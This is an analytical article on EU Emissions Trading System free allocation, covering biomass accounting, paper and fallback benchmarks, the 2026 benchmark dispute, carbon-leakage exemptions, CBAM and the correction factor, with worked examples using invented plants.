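Burning wood releases about twice as much CO2 per unit of energy as burning natural gas. Operators still report these emissions as zero and surrender no allowances for them if the wood meets EU sustainability criteria. The reasoning is that the trees absorbed this CO2 while they grew and that new trees will absorb it again. Countries record any lasting loss of forest carbon in their land-use accounts. Critics object that a forest can take decades to grow back.

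Pulp mills have biomass on site. A kraft pulp mill cooks wood chips in chemicals until the fibres separate. About half the wood dissolves into a liquid called black liquor, which the mill burns to recover the chemicals and raise steam. It can burn the bark too. An integrated mill, which makes pulp and paper on one site, uses this steam to dry its paper. A stand-alone paper mill buys its pulp and usually has to buy its fuel as well.

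Most of a paper machine's energy goes into drying, so a mill's emission intensity is roughly the heat it uses per tonne of paper multiplied by the emissions from each unit of heat. Suppose two mills each make 200,000 tonnes of newsprint a year. Mill F has a modern machine and a gas boiler that is 90% efficient. Mill G has an old machine that needs twice as much heat, but gets 95% of it from wood and 5% from gas.

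| | Mill F | Mill G |
|---|---|---|
| Heat used (gigajoules per tonne) | 4 | 8 |
| Emission intensity (tonnes of CO2 per tonne) | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| Emissions (tonnes of CO2) | 49,800 | 5,000 |
| Free allowances at the 2021–2025 value of 0.226 | 45,200 | 45,200 |
| Balance | 4,600 to buy | 40,200 to sell |
| Value at €73 | costs €0.3 million | earns €2.9 million |

Mill G ranks far above Mill F, although it wastes energy. Whether that is a flaw depends on what "efficient" means, which industry and the Commission's consultants disagreed about from the start. According to *Free allocation in the 3rd EU ETS period* (Stenqvist and Åhman, 2016), industry representatives wanted benchmarks that measured energy use and allowed for differences in fuel. The Directive lists biomass among the techniques the Commission must take into account, which supports judging mills by their emissions instead. Mill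 G does emit less fossil CO2, but its rank does not show whether its owner made an investment that others could copy or the mill is simply close to a forest.

### Paper benchmarks that never matched the best tenth

The 11 benchmarks for pulp and paper were originally based on natural gas. Ecofys took published figures for the heat that a good stand-alone mill needs and converted them into emissions as if the mill burned gas. The newsprint value of 0.298 corresponds to the emissions from producing about 4.8 gigajoules of heat per tonne in a 90% efficient gas boiler. The European paper industry's association disliked how Ecofys had grouped the products and thought 64 benchmarks would be ideal. After negotiations, the Commission added a few benchmarks and adjusted some values using data from real mills.

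Accounts of that last step differ. Stenqvist and Åhman describe the mill data as a test of values taken from the literature, whereas the Commission's 2011 Decision lists several kinds of paper among the products whose benchmark curves were drawn from single-product mills. In both accounts, the sample lacked the integrated mills, which burn the most biomass.

The European Commission's first revision used data from nearly all mills and showed how far the starting values were from the best tenth. The table combines those data with the values in the European Commission's 2026 Regulation, all per tonne of product:

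| | Newsprint | Uncoated fine paper | Tissue | Long-fibre kraft pulp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 2013–2020 | 0.298 | 0.318 | 0.334 | 0.060 |
| Top-10% average, 2016/2017 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.139 | 0.001 |
| Median, 2016/2017 | 0.157 | 0.273 | 0.352 | 0.055 |
| Benchmark, 2021–2025 | 0.226 | 0.242 | 0.254 | 0.046 |
| Top-10% average, 2021/2022 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.170 | 0.046 |
| Benchmark, 2026–2030 | 0.149 | 0.159 | 0.167 | 0.040 |

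For newsprint, the 2021–2025 benchmark was 32 times the average of the best tenth and well above the median, so even an ordinary mill had more free allowances than it needed. As with nitric acid, the revision formula would have produced a negative value without the 24% limit. Newsprint mills were due 1.31 million free allowances for 2021, compared with average emissions of 1.02 million tonnes in 2016/2017.

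In uncoated fine paper, which includes office paper, the median mill emitted more than the benchmark, so most mills were due fewer allowances than they needed. The industry as a whole was still due 3.15 million allowances against emissions of 2.49 million tonnes, because the largest mills were much cleaner than the small ones. The output-weighted average was 0.179 tonnes of emissions per tonne of paper, well below the median of 0.273.

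Tissue makers did worse. They typically buy pulp or use recovered paper, so they have little wood waste to burn, and they were due only 1.52 million allowances for emissions of 2.17 million tonnes. Under the 2026–2030 value, a tissue mill at the old median has to buy 0.185 allowances per tonne, which costs about €13.50. Across all 11 benchmarks, surpluses under some nearly offset shortfalls under others, with 17.8 million allowances for 18.5 million tonnes of emissions.

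### Who gained

Stenqvist and Åhman traced these differences mill by mill at the start of Phase 3. They compared the free allowances that Sweden, France and the UK planned to give their mills with the emissions recorded in the EU's registry. The share of biomass in each country's fuel largely explained the result:

| | Sweden | France | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass in the industry's fuel | about 90% | about 50% | about 5% |
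| Mills in Phase 3 | 52 | 87 | 36 |
| Free allowances in 2013 (millions) | 4.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Change from the previous allocation | roughly doubled | down 4% | down 16% |

Sweden's mills received almost five times as many allowances as they needed. The study gives three reasons for this besides the choice of gas as the reference fuel. Integrated mills need to buy less energy than the stand-alone mills on which the benchmarks were based. Many mills sell heat from wood to district heating networks and receive free allowances for that heat. Where no paper benchmark applied, as for some special pulps, the heat benchmark gave mills more allowances for using more steam, even if the steam came from biomass.

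Larger producers also fared better within Sweden. The ten largest, nine of them integrated, had emissions averaging only 20% of their free allocation, while six stand-alone mills among the ten smallest expected a shortfall. In the UK, more than half of the mills received fewer allowances than in 2012. A few large British mills gained because they bought steam from a separate power plant, which had to surrender the allowances for it. Some of that gain may have been illusory, since the power plant's owner could charge more for the steam.

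Swedish mills deserve credit for their low emissions, but the benchmarks can't have caused most of the reduction. The industry began replacing fossil fuels in the 1970s, and its emissions were last as high as the 2013 allocation in the early 1980s. The mills also halved their emissions between 2005 and 2012, with output almost unchanged, when allocation was still based on past emissions. The carbon price may have contributed to that reduction, but the study does not isolate its effect.

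Newsprint mills could receive far more free allowances than they needed, even as their business shrank. Five big Swedish mills emitted 200,000 tonnes of CO2 in 2012 and were due 1.25 million free allowances for 2013. Their owners expected to make 20–30% less paper than in 2007, but under the thresholds of that period the mills would keep the whole allocation.

The study covers three countries and mostly predicts what would happen in Phase 3. But the 2016/2017 data confirm its central claim, that the paper benchmarks did not represent the best tenth of installations, for every paper grade in the table. Tissue comes closest to being an exception.

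### One heat ranking for thousands of different plants

Paper mills make similar products, but the heat benchmark covers plants as different as dairies, chemical works, car factories and district heating networks. It applies to any plant whose measured heat falls outside the product benchmarks. In the first revision, 6,619 sub-installations used it, and the European Commission ranked 6,350 of them by emissions per terajoule of heat. Another 2,789 used the fuel benchmark, which applies where flames heat a material directly.

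| Tonnes of CO2 or allowances per terajoule | Heat | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 2013–2020 | 62.3 | 56.1 |
| Top-10% average, 2016/2017 | 1.6 | 34.3 |
| Median, 2016/2017 | 60.9 | 56.1 |
| Benchmark, 2021–2025 | 47.3 | 42.6 |
| Top-10% average, 2021/2022 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| Benchmark, 2026–2030 | 31.2 | 28.1 |

A plant's place in the heat ranking depends mostly on its fuel. Gas boilers emit about 70 tonnes per terajoule of heat at 80% efficiency and 59 at 95%, and the median lies in this range. Coal boilers emit around 100, and wood boilers are counted as emitting almost nothing. A more efficient gas boiler can move a plant up the middle of the ranking, but reaching the best tenth requires a different source of heat. Even a 100% efficient gas boiler would emit 56.1 tonnes, far more than the current benchmark of 31.2.

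The fuel ranking divides emissions by the fuel burned, so it does not measure efficiency. A kiln that uses half as much gas per tile as its competitor has the same intensity, 56.1, which was also the median in 2016/2017.

The fuel benchmark can discourage saving energy, because the activity level is the amount of fuel used. If a tile maker that burns 500 terajoules of gas a year cuts this by 100, its emissions fall by 5,610 tonnes. Under the original benchmark it would eventually have lost 5,610 free allowances, leaving it no lasting gain from the carbon market. Under the 2026–2030 benchmark it loses 2,810, leaving a gain of 2,800 allowances, worth about €204,000 a year. An operator who proves that better efficiency caused the drop can delay the loss, but the next period's allocation is still based on the lower fuel use.

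Replacing the gas with electricity pays much better. The European Commission notes in the 2026 Regulation that the heat and fuel benchmarks now also cover heat made from electricity. A tile maker that electrifies its kiln can therefore keep receiving allowances for the heat while its on-site emissions disappear.

This change may help explain why the average of the best tenth for fuel fell by 70% in five years. The fallback benchmarks do not include emissions from purchased electricity, so electric furnaces presumably enter the ranking at or near zero. If nothing else had changed, these furnaces would have had to fill about 70% of the places in the best tenth to produce such a fall. That is a large share, so more use of biomass or changes in which plants took part probably contributed too.

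The average for heat instead rose from 1.6 to 7.2, probably because of a 2023 amendment to the Directive. Since 2026, a plant leaves the carbon market if sustainable biomass causes more than 95% of its emissions, counting the CO2 from wood for this purpose. Lawmakers wanted to stop such plants from collecting allowances they did not need. The Commission ranked only plants that were covered by the Directive and had applied for free allowances, so many of the cleanest would have dropped out of the ranking. This could also explain the rise for long-fibre kraft pulp, from 0.001 to 0.046. The rule also gives a mill at 96% an incentive to burn a little more gas, which could let it keep its free allowances.

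### Progress that did not happen

The revision formula assumes that each starting value was the average of the best tenth in 2007/2008. The starting value for heat, 62.3, came instead from a gas boiler, and the Commission's staff had put the cleanest tenth at 6.4. Comparing 62.3 with the 2021/2022 average of 7.2 gives an improvement of 88% in 14 years, which the formula extends to 126% by 2027/2028. The formula therefore counts the difference between a gas boiler and a wood boiler as progress over time. If the staff's estimate was about right, the best tenth had not improved at all.

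The legal limits alone determined the cut, which was first 24% and then 50%. The same happened to the fuel benchmark and to most kinds of paper. In these cases, the data collected from thousands of plants only confirmed that the largest cut applied.

The original values may still have been wrong, and even the current heat benchmark of 31.2 is more than four times the latest average of the best tenth. But a top tenth made up of plants that burn wood is a poor guide for a dairy or tile maker that cannot get enough wood.

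### The dispute of 2026

Both fallback benchmarks fell by 34% between 2025 and 2026. A tile maker that burns 500 terajoules of gas a year emits 28,050 tonnes of CO2. Its free allocation dropped from 21,300 to 14,050 allowances, so the cost of buying the rest rose from about €0.5 million to €1.0 million.

Industries facing such cuts, and some governments, called for freezing the benchmarks at their 2021–2025 values. Makuch (2026) reports in *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions* that countries and heavy industry immediately attacked the Commission's method when it formally proposed the new values in May 2026.

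National representatives voted on the new values on 15 June, with seventeen countries in favour, five against and five abstaining. The Commission had won the vote by promising to review its method and give industry more free allowances. Carbon Pulse's *EU states back updated free allocation benchmarks* (2026) reported that day that this included a commitment to propose more specific fallback values in July. The Commission wrote this promise into the preamble of the Regulation it adopted on 26 June. The values stayed as proposed, partly because governments needed a legal basis for the 2026 allocations, which were already half a year late.

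The separate proposal followed in mid-July, alongside a wider reform that would allow heavy industry to keep emitting well into the 2040s (Makuch, 2026, *EU loosens carbon market rules to let industry pollute for longer*). Because the two were separate, lawmakers could act on the fallback benchmarks first. Governments agreed their position on 16 September.

The European Parliament adopted its own text on 22 October, with 474 votes in favour, 82 against and 28 abstentions. Votemap's *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030*, a summary of the parliamentary record, shows broad support from the centre-left to the far right. The Greens and The Left tried to have the proposal rejected and lost by 94 votes to 482. Parliament's text let the Commission set a separate fuel benchmark for an industry whose plants clearly perform very differently from the EU-wide value. It also set aside some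 unused allowances for a fund that would, among other things, modernise district heating.

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, reached a provisional deal on 12 November. That night the Council described a "safety cushion" of roughly 121 million free allowances for energy-intensive sectors at risk of carbon leakage, according to The Brussels Times. EUbusiness' *EU institutions agree new rules for free carbon allowances* (2026) adds that the Commission will set sector-specific fuel benchmarks for 2026–2030 and that the ceramics industry stands to gain most from them. Both institutions still had to approve the deal formally, and the Commission then had to work out the new values.

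The extra allowances would undo most of the cut. The first revision's figures for sectors on the carbon-leakage list give a rough idea of the scale, if their use of heat and fuel stays the same and before any reduction for CBAM:

| Basis of allocation | Free allowances a year (millions) | Share of 2016/2017 emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2025 benchmarks | 92.8 | 77% |
| 2026–2030 benchmarks | 61.2 | 51% |
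| 2026–2030 benchmarks plus the deal | 85.4 | 71% |

A freeze would have given these sectors about 158 million more allowances over five years than the new benchmarks. The deal gives them 121 million more, about three quarters of that amount. EUbusiness values the deal at more than €10 billion, which assumes a price above €80 per allowance. At €73, it would be worth €8.8 billion.

### Whether the extra allowances are justified

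Industry's best argument is that the fallback rankings compare plants that have too little in common. A ceramics maker needs a clean, steady flame at very high temperatures and cannot simply burn wood chips in its kiln. If the best tenth consists largely of plants with their own biomass or with processes that are easy to electrify, it does not show what a good ceramics plant can achieve. And because the starting values were based on gas, the formula required cuts based on progress that probably never occurred.

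Governments that backed the deal put more weight on investment and jobs. Ireland's energy minister, Darragh O'Brien, speaking for them, said it would provide "the predictability industry needs for the sustainable transition" and help keep production in the EU. A factory that closes because of its carbon bill cannot install an electric kiln later. But predictability is also an argument against the deal, because lawmakers reopened the values within weeks of their adoption. A company that electrified expecting lower benchmarks now sees its gas-burning competitors receive more help.

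Environmental groups' best argument is that both fallback values were already several times the average of the best tenth of installations, so the deal moves them further from the legal standard. The deal also weakens the reward for saving fuel. If negotiators spread the extra allowances evenly over all the heat and fuel in the table, the fuel benchmark would rise to about 40 allowances per terajoule. A gas user would keep only 29% of the saving in carbon costs from burning less, down from 50% at the current value.

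The case for sector-specific fuel benchmarks is stronger than the case for 121 million extra allowances. Ranking ceramics plants against each other would set a target that some of them have met, although it would also give every industry a reason to argue that it is a special case, as lime and mineral wool producers did in 2009. The Commission designed its proposal to increase free allocation without triggering the correction factor, so the total depended partly on the room left under the legal limit, and not on any ranking.

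## The carbon-leakage exemptions

The November 2026 deal reserves its extra allowances for sectors at risk of carbon leakage. For most plants, being in an at-risk sector is worth far more than the deal, because it determines whether a plant gets its full benchmark amount or less than a third of it.

### Two rates of allocation

When lawmakers introduced the benchmarks in 2009, they planned to phase out free allowances for industry. A sector's free allocation would start at 80% of its benchmark amount in 2013 and fall by about seven percentage points a year to 30% in 2020. Sectors that the Commission listed as exposed to carbon leakage were exempt from these cuts and kept 100%.

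In 2018, lawmakers kept the exemption for Phase 4. They gave other sectors 30% until 2026, then 22.5% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 7.5% in 2029 and nothing in 2030. A table in López Hernández's briefing puts the first cut in 2026, but the Directive and the briefing's text put it after 2026. District heating stays at 30% until 2030.

The Commission can list a whole industry or a single product. Concentrated tomato puree and kaolin, a white clay, are listed as products, while lignite mining, natural gas extraction and the casting of light metals are not listed at all.

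### How a sector gets on the list

In Phase 3, the Commission used two measures. The first was the extra cost of the carbon market, including higher electricity prices, as a share of the industry's gross value added (roughly its sales minus what it buys from other companies). The second was trade intensity, which is imports plus exports divided by EU turnover plus imports, counting only trade with countries outside the EU. A sector qualified if it met any one of three conditions:

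- Costs of at least 5% of value added and trade intensity above 10%
- Costs of at least 30% of value added
- Trade intensity above 30%

The Commission assumed a carbon price of €30. It kept that figure when it renewed the list in 2014, although allowances then cost around €6, so the test overstated carbon costs about fivefold.

For the Phase 4 test, the Commission multiplies a sector's trade intensity by its emissions in kilograms of CO2 per euro of value added, including emissions from purchased electricity, without assuming a carbon price. A sector qualifies if the result is above 0.2. If the result is between 0.15 and 0.2, or if the sector emits more than 1.5 kilograms per euro, it can ask for a closer assessment of its profits, market and options for cutting emissions.

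Here are two invented industries, each with €1 billion of value added. For simplicity, the cost calculation assumes that each pays for all its emissions.

| | Kiln industry | Machine builders |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions (tonnes of CO2) | 12 million | 20,000 |
| Turnover, imports, exports (€ billion) | 2.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.0, 1.0, 1.4 |
| Trade intensity | 0.2 ÷ 2.5 = 8% | 2.4 ÷ 4.0 = 60% |
| Carbon cost at €30, share of value added | 36% | 0.06% |
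| Phase 3 result | Listed for cost | Listed for trade |
| Emissions per euro (kilograms) | 12 | 0.02 |
| Phase 4 score | 12 × 0.08 = 0.96 | 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012 |
| Phase 4 result | Listed | Not listed |

Machine builders qualified in Phase 3 although their carbon costs were trivial because, like most sectors on the first list, they qualified through trade alone. The Phase 4 test removed many of these sectors, but it also favours industries that emit a lot for each euro they earn. If an entire industry halves its emissions, its score halves too, and it may drop off the next list. A single plant has little influence on that score, so the test probably has little effect on any one owner's decisions.

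### How much of industry was exempt

Sectors on the shortened Phase 4 list still produce 94% of industrial emissions, according to the European Court of Auditors. The list is much shorter but covers nearly as much of those emissions, because most of the sectors removed, such as machine building, had many companies but few emissions.

The exemption therefore determined how much industry had to pay. If listed sectors had received 30% like other sectors, the 546 million allowances due under the benchmarks in 2021 would have been roughly 375 million lower, worth about €27 billion at €73 each. This is only an estimate, because it assumes that listed and unlisted plants are equally far from their benchmarks.

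The auditors criticised the EU for treating all listed sectors alike, whereas California and Québec sort theirs into high, medium and low risk. In the EU, a sector with a score of 0.21 gets 100% of its benchmark amount, the same as a sector with a score of 5. A sector with a score of 0.19 gets 30% unless it qualifies for the list through a closer assessment. For a plant with a benchmark amount of 100,000 allowances, the difference is 70,000 allowances, or €5.1 million a year.

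The auditors also objected that the tests ignore whether companies can pass carbon costs on to their customers. Companies that can do so are less likely to leave. When the Commission prepared the Phase 4 rules, it had estimates of how much of the cost different industries could pass on, but it did not use them to set those industries' allocation. The auditors recommended grouping sectors by high, moderate and light exposure. The Commission considered such tiers in 2021, but the list still has only one tier.

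### Asking managers whether they would leave

Trade and emissions are indirect signs of leakage risk. Martin, Muûls, de Preux and Wagner (2014) tried to measure it directly in *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*. In 2009, interviewers telephoned managers at 761 manufacturing companies in six European countries and asked whether carbon pricing would force them to move production abroad or close. They scored the answers from 1, for no effect, to 5, for complete closure or relocation. A score of 3 meant losing at least 10% of production. The interviewers also asked how the answer would change if the company received free allowances for 80% of its emissions.

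The average score was well below 3, so most managers did not expect a large move. The economists also used the two answers together to estimate how much free allowances reduced each company's risk of leaving. This estimate matters because giving free allowances to a company that would stay without them does not prevent leakage.

Suppose a government has 100 free allowances to give to two companies with 1,000 jobs each. The first has a 2% chance of leaving however many it gets. The second has a 30% chance of leaving with none and a 10% chance with all 100, and each allowance lowers that chance by the same amount. If the government splits the allowances equally, the expected loss is 20 + 200 = 220 jobs. If it gives them all to the second company, the expected loss is 20 + 100 = 120 jobs.

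Martin and colleagues applied this reasoning to the companies in their sample and found that a better distribution of the same number of allowances would cut the total risk of job losses by more than half compared with the EU's rules. They concluded that the EU was substantially overcompensating industry for the risk it faced.

*On the Empirical Content of Carbon Leakage Criteria in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme*, a companion paper from the same year, used interviews with almost 400 managers at regulated companies to check the Phase 3 exemption tests. Managers in carbon-intensive industries reported a higher risk of relocation, but reported risk was not related to overall trade intensity, the basis for most exemptions. The paper estimated that two simple changes to the tests could raise up to €3 billion a year in extra auction revenue.

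Managers have a reason to exaggerate the harm a policy does to them when researchers ask about it. If they did, the true risk was lower and the overcompensation larger. A more serious limitation is that the managers were predicting in 2009 how they would respond to carbon prices they had not yet faced, and a manager who expected €30 might answer differently at €73. The Phase 4 test fits these findings better than the old one because trade alone no longer qualifies a sector, but it still does not measure how much difference an allowance would make.

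### Little leakage, and two explanations for it

Studies of companies' actual behaviour have mostly found little harm from the carbon market. Hagendorn, Hattemer and Kalantzis (2024) review several in *A positive trade-off*. One followed manufacturers across Europe from 2005 to 2009 and found no negative effect on nine measures of economic performance. Another found no significant economic harm between 2005 and 2012. But an Italian study found a small loss of productivity, which varied by industry.

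The European Court of Auditors cites a study for the Commission that found no evidence of leakage. It also cites an OECD study of the market's first ten years, whose researchers agreed that listed sectors faced fierce competition but found that regulated companies did better than comparable unregulated ones. This suggests that free allowances may have more than covered the regulated companies' costs.

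Defenders of free allocation reply that the allowances prevented leakage. The early evidence cannot settle this, as cement illustrates. At the 2012 allowance price of €8, a kiln emitting the later median of 0.816 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker would have had to pay for only 0.05 tonnes under the first benchmark, or about €0.40 per tonne of clinker. Shipping a tonne from Egypt cost about 50 times as much, so nobody would have moved production to avoid the carbon cost. Without free allowances and at a price of €73, the same kiln would pay almost €60 per tonne of clinker, and the early data provide very little evidence of what would happen under those conditions.

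Free allowances keep production in the EU only if a company loses them when it moves production abroad. The thresholds of 2013–2020 discouraged complete closure, but an owner could still replace up to half of a plant's production with imports and sell the spare allowances. The 15% rule has largely prevented this since 2021.

### Sectors that lost their protection

The shorter Phase 4 list allows a better test because some sectors lost most of their free allowances in 2021 while others kept theirs. Hagendorn and colleagues compared the two groups using data on manufacturing sectors in EU countries from 2012 to 2022. They excluded the most carbon-intensive sectors to make the groups similar, and also excluded sectors that had qualified for the list through a special assessment.

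Across all sectors, a 1% rise in the carbon price was associated with a 0.05% fall in direct emissions and a 0.04% rise in turnover per tonne emitted. The price increased about fivefold between 2018 and 2022, which by this estimate would reduce emissions by about 8%. Sectors that had lost their listed status responded more strongly, though their production and prices changed only slightly. The researchers suggest that companies responded by investing at home rather than moving their dirtiest production abroad.

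This evidence answers part of the defenders' objection, since these sectors did lose protection. But the study covers only two years after the change, and building a factory elsewhere takes longer. Both years were also unusual, with a recovery from the pandemic followed by very high gas prices. Comparing the groups helps account for shocks that hit both equally, but gas prices may have affected them differently. Inflation can also distort the measure of carbon efficiency, because it raises turnover even if a factory runs exactly as before.

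Most importantly, the comparison excludes industries such as cement and steel, where carbon costs are highest and the leakage argument is strongest. The results support removing free allowances from sectors near the threshold, but they are not good evidence that a steelworks with no other protection from cheaper imports could lose all of its free allowances without moving production.

### Charging imports instead

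CBAM is meant to provide that protection. Importers of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers and hydrogen have to pay for the emissions from making these goods, at a price based on the EU allowance price. They pay for only part of the emissions while EU producers still get free allowances, and the charge grows as those allowances shrink.

Suppose a foreign kiln and an EU kiln both emit 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker. If the import charge follows the EU benchmark of 0.656, each faces a carbon cost of about €19 per tonne of clinker in 2026, €41 in 2030 and €66 once free allocation ends. The EU producer has no carbon-related reason to move abroad, and both producers have a reason to cut emissions. Actual import charges differ somewhat because they use their own benchmarks and may give credit for a carbon price paid abroad.

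CBAM also lets EU producers raise their prices, because it makes imports more expensive. *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026), a summary of a position paper by the campaign group Sandbag, reports that flat steel prices rose by €13 a tonne in January 2026 and argues that this was well above the increase in steelmakers' net carbon costs. The margin looks smaller when calculated from the benchmarks. Between 2025 and 2026, a blast furnace owner lost about 0.071 free allowances per tonne of iron, worth €5. A works that also makes a tonne of sintered ore for each tonne of iron lost another €5 or so. The price increase would cover both losses, but only narrowly, and other changes in the steel market could have contributed to it.

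Neder also calculates that CBAM removed only about €230 million worth of free allowances from iron and steel plants in 2026. This is plausible, since a 2.5% cut for roughly 86 million tonnes of hot metal comes to 2.7 million allowances, or €196 million, before counting other steel products. The cut will be much larger around 2030, when the industry loses almost half of its allocation.

The auditors pointed out before the EU adopted CBAM that a charge on imports does not help a European company selling abroad to customers who can buy from producers with no carbon costs. Free allowances do help that company, but it loses them as CBAM is phased in. The charge can also miss goods further down the supply chain, so a company may pay more for European steel and then compete with imported machines that carry no charge.

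### The proposal to extend free allocation to 2038

Under current law, free allowances for CBAM goods end in 2034. In a statement published by the Council of the EU (2025), Austria asked for free allocation to continue beyond that year and to decline more slowly from 2028. On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed both changes.

According to Dwyer, the proposal would restore 15% of the allocation that CBAM removes, starting in 2028, and move the end of free allocation to 2038. The table shows the share of the calculated allocation that a plant would receive if the 15% applies equally each year:

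| | Current law | With 15% of the cut restored |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 2027 | 95% | 95% |
| 2028 | 90% | 91.5% |
| 2029 | 77.5% | 80.9% |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 58.8% |
| 2031 | 39% | 48.2% |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| 2033 | 14% | 26.9% |
| 2034 | 0% | 15% |

In 2030, a blast furnace would get about 0.73 allowances per tonne of iron instead of 0.64. At the industry's 2016/2017 output, that is about 7.8 million extra allowances a year, worth €570 million.

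Sectors on the carbon-leakage list but outside CBAM, such as paper, glass and ceramics, currently have no end date for free allocation, although the list expires in 2030. Two law firms describe the proposed ETS revision differently for these sectors. Linklaters' *EU ETS Commission publishes proposal for the revised Emissions Trading System* says the leakage rules would end in 2038, with up to 100% of the benchmark amount allocated until then. Chatham Partners' *EU ETS reform briefing* says free allocation and leakage protection would continue through 2040.

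From 2031, the proposal would also require companies to invest in return for their free allowances. They would get 80% after submitting a plan for cutting emissions in the EU, and the other 20% only after making the investments and achieving the promised cuts. Linklaters says the investment must equal the full value of the free allowances. According to ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets, an operator that moves its activities outside the EU would have to return allowances it had received. That would address leakage more directly than the current list, under which companies receive allowances because their industry might leave, but don't have to commit to staying.

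Supporters of the extension argue that CBAM is new, does not protect exporters, and may fail to stop some leakage. Opponents reply that companies that invested expecting a 2034 end date will lose part of their advantage over those that waited. The case for helping exporters is reasonable, but the proposal restores allowances for all production of CBAM goods, including goods sold only within the EU, which the import charge already protects.

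The proposal is still under negotiation. Makuch (2026), in *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul*, reported that ministers disagreed most over the investment conditions when they met in Dublin in late July. Peter Liese, who leads the European Parliament's work on the reform, published a draft report on 11 September that would also increase free allocation, according to Neder. Environment ministers discussed the reform again on 12 October (Council of the EU, *Environment Council*, 2026).

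In mid-November, a leaked compromise contained concessions on free allowances that environmental groups opposed, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026). A week later, eight countries jointly defended the carbon market against calls for delay (Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026)). Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of December, wanted the reform approved by then, but an earlier Council document aimed for the first quarter of 2027. On 1 December, governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen CBAM (the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026)). Until they agree on the wider reform and adopt it, the 2034 end date remains law.

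### Exposure against cleanliness

Plants A and B, the two invented plants that emit 1.0 and 0.7 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of product, show how much a sector's status matters compared with a plant's own emissions. The table shows each plant's yearly carbon cost in millions of euros under current law, with the benchmark still at 0.8 and the allowance price at €73:

| Status of the product | A, 2026 | B, 2026 | A, 2030 | B, 2030 |
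|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, outside CBAM | 14.6 | earns 7.3 | 14.6 | earns 7.3 |
| Listed, under CBAM | 16.1 | earns 5.8 | 42.9 | 21.0 |
| Not listed | 55.5 | 33.6 | 73.0 | 51.1 |

Plant B's advantage of €21.9 million is the same in every case. For a product outside CBAM, being on the carbon-leakage list is worth €40.9 million to either plant in 2026 and €58.4 million in 2030. A clean plant in an unlisted sector therefore pays more than twice as much in 2026 as a dirty plant in a listed one.

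A sector's exposure to carbon leakage affected how many free allowances a plant received, but the plant's own emissions per tonne of product did not. The carbon-leakage list rarely separated one large emitter from another, however, because it covered 94% of industrial emissions. Among listed plants, the benchmark and their own emissions explained most of the differences in carbon costs per tonne of product. CBAM is now changing this by dividing the listed sectors. By 2030, a steelworks will get about half of its benchmark amount while a paper mill still gets all of it, regardless of which has cut its emissions more.

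## Special rules for the best tenth and the dirtiest fifth

In 2023, lawmakers added two rules that tie a plant's free allocation to its own place on the benchmark curve, which had not affected the calculation in the first ten years of benchmarking. The cleanest plants are now exempt from the correction factor, the uniform cut that applies when claims for free allowances exceed the amount available. The dirtiest fifth lose 20% of their free allocation unless they have an approved plan for becoming climate-neutral.

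### A cut for every plant, 2013–2020

In Phase 3, the maximum amount of free allowances for industry depended on its past emissions and fell each year with the cap. Plants' claims under the benchmarks added up to more than this maximum, so the Commission multiplied them all by the same correction factor, which was 94.27% in 2013 and 78.01% in 2020. López Hernández puts the average cut over the period at close to 14%.

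Suppose a cement kiln emitted exactly as much as the Phase 3 benchmark of 0.766 and made one million tonnes of clinker every year, the same as its historical output:

| | 2013 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions (tonnes of CO2) | 766,000 | 766,000 |
| Correction factor | 94.27% | 78.01% |
| Free allowances | 722,100 | 597,600 |
| Allowances to buy | 43,900 | 168,400 |
| Cost at €73 | €3.2 million | €12.3 million |

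The 2020 shortfall actually cost less, around €4.2 million, because allowances were then about €25 each. To avoid buying any, the kiln would have had to emit less than 0.598 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker, barely more than the limestone alone gives off. Even the best tenth of kilns averaged 0.722 tonnes in 2016/2017.

A kiln emitting 0.95 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker lost the same 168,400 allowances in 2020. The factor therefore didn't change the cost difference between clean and dirty kilns, but a plant that met its benchmark no longer got enough free allowances to cover its emissions.

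Companies in several countries went to court to get a higher factor, arguing that the maximum for industry should include emissions from waste gases burned to generate electricity. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in April 2016, in a separate judgment from the one that upheld the hot metal benchmark. However, it found that the Commission had calculated the maximum incorrectly. The maximum was supposed to include past emissions from plants that first joined the market in 2013, but the Commission had also counted newly covered emissions at plants already in it.

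Correcting the data lowered the maximum, so the factor for 2020 fell from the planned 82.44% to 78.01%. As a result, the companies that had sued for more allowances received fewer. The kiln in the example lost about 33,900 allowances in 2020. The Court let earlier allocations stand, and the lower factor applied from 2018.

### The exemption for the cleanest plants

If the exemption had existed in 2020, a kiln that qualified would have received its full 766,000 allowances. The legal wording covers only plants whose emissions are below the average of the 10% most efficient installations. Both López Hernández and Europalov's *Kvotedirektivet om handel med CO2* (2026), which reproduces a Norwegian government note, give the usual description, that the exemption covers the whole group. In grey clinker, about half of the 19 plants in the best tenth might qualify. Where the best tenth is a single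 plant, as in adipic acid, its emissions equal the average, so on a literal reading it would not qualify unless it improved further.

The exemption would also help some plants that don't need it. If the factor returned to 78.01%, a newsprint mill emitting 0.01 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of paper would get 0.149 free allowances per tonne with the exemption and 0.116 without it, so it would have a large surplus either way. A lime plant emitting 0.770 tonnes would get 0.693 with the exemption and 0.541 without it, so it would have to buy allowances in both cases.

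The exemption would leave fewer free allowances for other plants, because the maximum stays the same. If exempt plants accounted for 8% of all claims and the total had to shrink to 78%, the factor for the other plants would be (78 − 8) ÷ 92, or about 76%.

### Why the factor stays at 100% until 2030

The exemption has had no effect so far because the factor was 100% in 2021–2025. The European Commission's *Decisión de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1862 de la Comisión* (2026) keeps it at 100% through 2030.

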